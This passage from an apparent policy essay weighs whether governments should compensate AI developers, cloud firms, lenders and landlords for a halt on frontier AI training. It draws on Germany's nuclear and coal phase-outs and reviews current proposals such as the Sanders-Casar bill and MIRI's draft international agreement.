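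Meanwhile, the US government was encouraging investment. In January 2025 President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard*. The government also took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, Axios reports. In early September 2026, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating new AI regulators, according to Forkast. Sanders and Casar announced their bill a day later.

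This encouragement would count for little under the German test. Nuclear operators could not rely on the governing parties' promise to extend reactor lives until the Bundestag had voted for it. No American law guarantees that companies may train models of any size, and a White House event is a much weaker basis for reliance than a vote in parliament.

But if that strict standard applies to encouragement, it should in fairness apply to warnings too. The European Commission thought RWE should have expected limits on coal because Germany had adopted official climate targets. AI investors have mostly heard warnings from scientists, employees and a few members of Congress, while the president has resisted calls for more oversight, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The laying-hens ruling is more favourable to the government,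 because the court gave weight to the debate already under way about stricter rules.

The 2023 warnings show that investors knew a halt was possible, but are weak evidence that they should have expected one, especially a lender or landlord who had no part in the debate. A developer whose leaders had called for a slowdown would find it harder to claim surprise.

A government could avoid much of this argument by announcing that it will pay nothing for equipment ordered after a set date. The announcement would not bind a court, but it would make later claims much weaker.

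### Whether money would buy consent

Germany negotiated with companies that already had reasons to leave coal, which helps explain why RWE gave up its last eight years of coal so cheaply in 2022. AI developers, by contrast, expect their most profitable years to be ahead of them. Compensation for stranded chips would be a small fraction of the $1.8 trillion or more that investors expected Anthropic to be worth.

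The amount a company would accept also depends on what it thinks will happen if it refuses. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion if it can keep training and $400 billion if it can't. It would need $600 billion to be no worse off. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress will impose the same halt without paying, it should accept $300 billion. At 95% it should accept $30 billion. Owners probably bid low in Germany's hard coal auctions for a similar reason, since they expected to face unpaid closure orders later.

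The threat to AI companies is currently weak. Cappelletti writes that the Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If the developer in the example thinks there is a 5% chance of an unpaid halt, it will still want $570 billion in compensation.

Money may not be the main obstacle, though. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Neither company has had to act on these statements. But if the two men meant what they said, a reliable way to check that rivals have stopped would win more support for a pause than compensation would.

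Payment is more likely to help with cloud companies, lenders and landlords. Most of them don't expect to own the first superintelligence, and their contracts make their losses easier to measure. They could also lobby hard against a halt that left them with unpaid bills. Guaranteeing part of the rent on existing contracts for a few years would cost much less than paying a developer's shareholders the profits they hope for.

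But a promise of compensation could lead companies to build even more before a halt, because they would expect the government to cover their losses. The German lignite deal created a similar incentive by rewarding owners who planned to keep their plants open. A cut-off date would help here too.

The AI Futures Project proposes a cheaper way to limit the companies' losses. In its simplest version of a pause, companies would have to use all their computing to serve outside customers, so they would keep earning money but couldn't train new models. A later stage might reserve only 70% for customers. Inference prices would probably fall, and the group admits that companies could stockpile training data for later. Even so, the revenue from customers would cover part of the loss without public money. Germany could not do the same for a lignite plant that had to stop selling power.

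### Whether anyone could pay

Germany could easily afford the payments. Nuclear and lignite compensation comes to at most €6.8 billion, spread over up to two decades. That total is a little over 1% of the roughly €500 billion the federal government spends each year.

For the United States, the answer depends on what the government is paying for. Federal revenue is roughly $5 trillion a year. The first two rows of the table apply the results for the invented cluster to $500 billion of equipment, the announced size of Stargate.

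| What the sum represents | Amount | Share of a year's federal revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book value minus reuse value | $65 billion | 1.3% |
| Forgone profit on the equipment | $155 billion | 3% |
| Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations | $901 billion | 18% |
| Half the value of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | 140% |

These comparisons are very rough, since Stargate is unfinished and not all of its budget is for chips. Even so, the government could clearly afford to pay for stranded equipment but not for the full value that investors give AI companies.

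The $7 trillion figure is Sanders's own, for a bill that would move money from AI companies to the public, the opposite of compensation. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). If the public owned half of these companies, it would also bear half of any loss from a halt. Compensation would then make less sense, because half of what taxpayers paid the companies would belong to the public fund.

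An international halt would raise the question of which country pays. Germany compensated companies for plants on its own territory, under laws its own parliament had passed. The Constitutional Court made sure the nuclear operators were adequately compensated, and the European Commission checked whether the lignite companies were being overpaid. No existing court could do either for a worldwide halt.

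The simplest arrangement would have each country compensate its own companies. But then the United States would pay most of the compensation, while every country would benefit from the lower risk. Other governments might contribute if they thought the danger was serious enough, but they would also have an incentive to let the United States pay.

Countries could also compensate each other with something other than money. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes giving China equal access to the world's supply of computer chips if it bans recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. This might win over a government and would please companies that sell chips, but it would not compensate an American developer for the losses from having to stop training.

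### Whether the halt would last

Germany could close power stations because it had other sources of electricity, including imports. Even so, it delayed some closures during the energy crisis and may still delay others. If a government that supported the phase-outs delayed closures, a less committed one could easily abandon an AI halt.

An AI halt would be less disruptive than a coal or nuclear phase-out in one respect, because customers could keep using existing models, whereas electricity users need a continuous supply of power. The main loss would be future progress. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the Sanders-Casar bill, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. That argument would become more persuasive the longer a halt lasted without a disaster.

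Foreign competition would be a bigger problem for an AI halt than it was for Germany's phase-outs. Power stations in neighbouring countries could help supply Germany with electricity after it closed its own. If one country stopped training AI, foreign developers would weaken the effect of the halt and give that country a reason to restart. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think an agreement between the United States and China, without global enforcement, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

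A halt could also fail if researchers kept finding cheaper ways to train models, whereas no comparable discovery could have let RWE generate power from a closed plant. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, cites an estimate that training a model like GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. A government could pay owners to leave large clusters idle while other companies made the same progress on smaller ones.

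To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computing. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover many models like those companies have already trained. The agreement would also prohibit clusters of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. These restrictions would be more likely to last than a limit on large clusters alone, but they would affect far more owners and so produce far more compensation claims.

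If a government pays AI companies for a halt, it should pay yearly rather than all at once. A company might resume training within days, whereas a closed reactor is difficult to restart. Yearly payments would give the company a reason to keep to the agreement, and the contract could require repayment if the company broke the rules. Vattenfall accepted a similar condition when it promised not to start another arbitration case. The contract should also say what happens if the government lifts the halt early, which Germany left out when it paid for the lignite reserve.

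### What current proposals say about compensation

Plans for a halt cover enforcement in much more detail than companies' losses. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes a pause until a new federal agency has rules in place, prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the law. The summary doesn't mention compensation. Companies could still sue under the Takings Clause, because Congress can't remove a constitutional right by leaving it out of a bill.

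Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but think the alternative is worse. The agreement would let people keep using existing AI, which would reduce those costs. To persuade reluctant countries to join, they suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Leahy and Alfour don't propose paying companies either. They want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with trade restrictions and other penalties for countries that refuse to cooperate. The agreements they propose would take effect only once enough countries had joined. This delay would give companies some warning and so could reduce compensation claims, though that isn't its purpose.

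The AI Futures Project's longer plan, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through action by the United States and China. Today's chips would be obsolete well before then, so compensation for them would be a minor issue compared with compensation for long leases and new factories.

### Whether companies should be paid to stop building something dangerous

Many people would object to paying AI companies at all. If a product could kill everyone, its developers have no obvious right to the profits, and it seems wrong to make the people they endangered pay them to stop. The developers also knew about the danger. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman as calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

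The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that big technology companies have already protected themselves so well that they will gain whether or not their bets on AI succeed. Compensation would remove one more of their risks. It would also pay the most to the companies that had built the most, including those that sped up when others called for caution.

The German nuclear case gives little support for compensating AI companies. Supporters of compensation can point out that Germany paid its nuclear operators even though the Constitutional Court accepted that parliament could close reactors for safety reasons. But the operators' claims rested on guarantees and encouragement written into law, and AI companies have no such guarantee.

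The case for compensation is stronger for people who did not choose to build dangerous models. A pension fund that lent money for a data centre may have expected the centre to run ordinary business software. Refusing to compensate the fund would do little to punish the developer, and might lead the fund to oppose a halt it might otherwise have supported.

A practical argument for paying developers who don't deserve it is that $65 billion would be a bargain if it secured a halt that prevented even a small chance of human extinction. However, nobody has shown that this sum would persuade a developer to stop, and Congress could spend it without getting an effective halt. A more defensible offer would cover part of the losses on leases and loans signed before a cut-off date, and pay nothing for the models developers had hoped to train.
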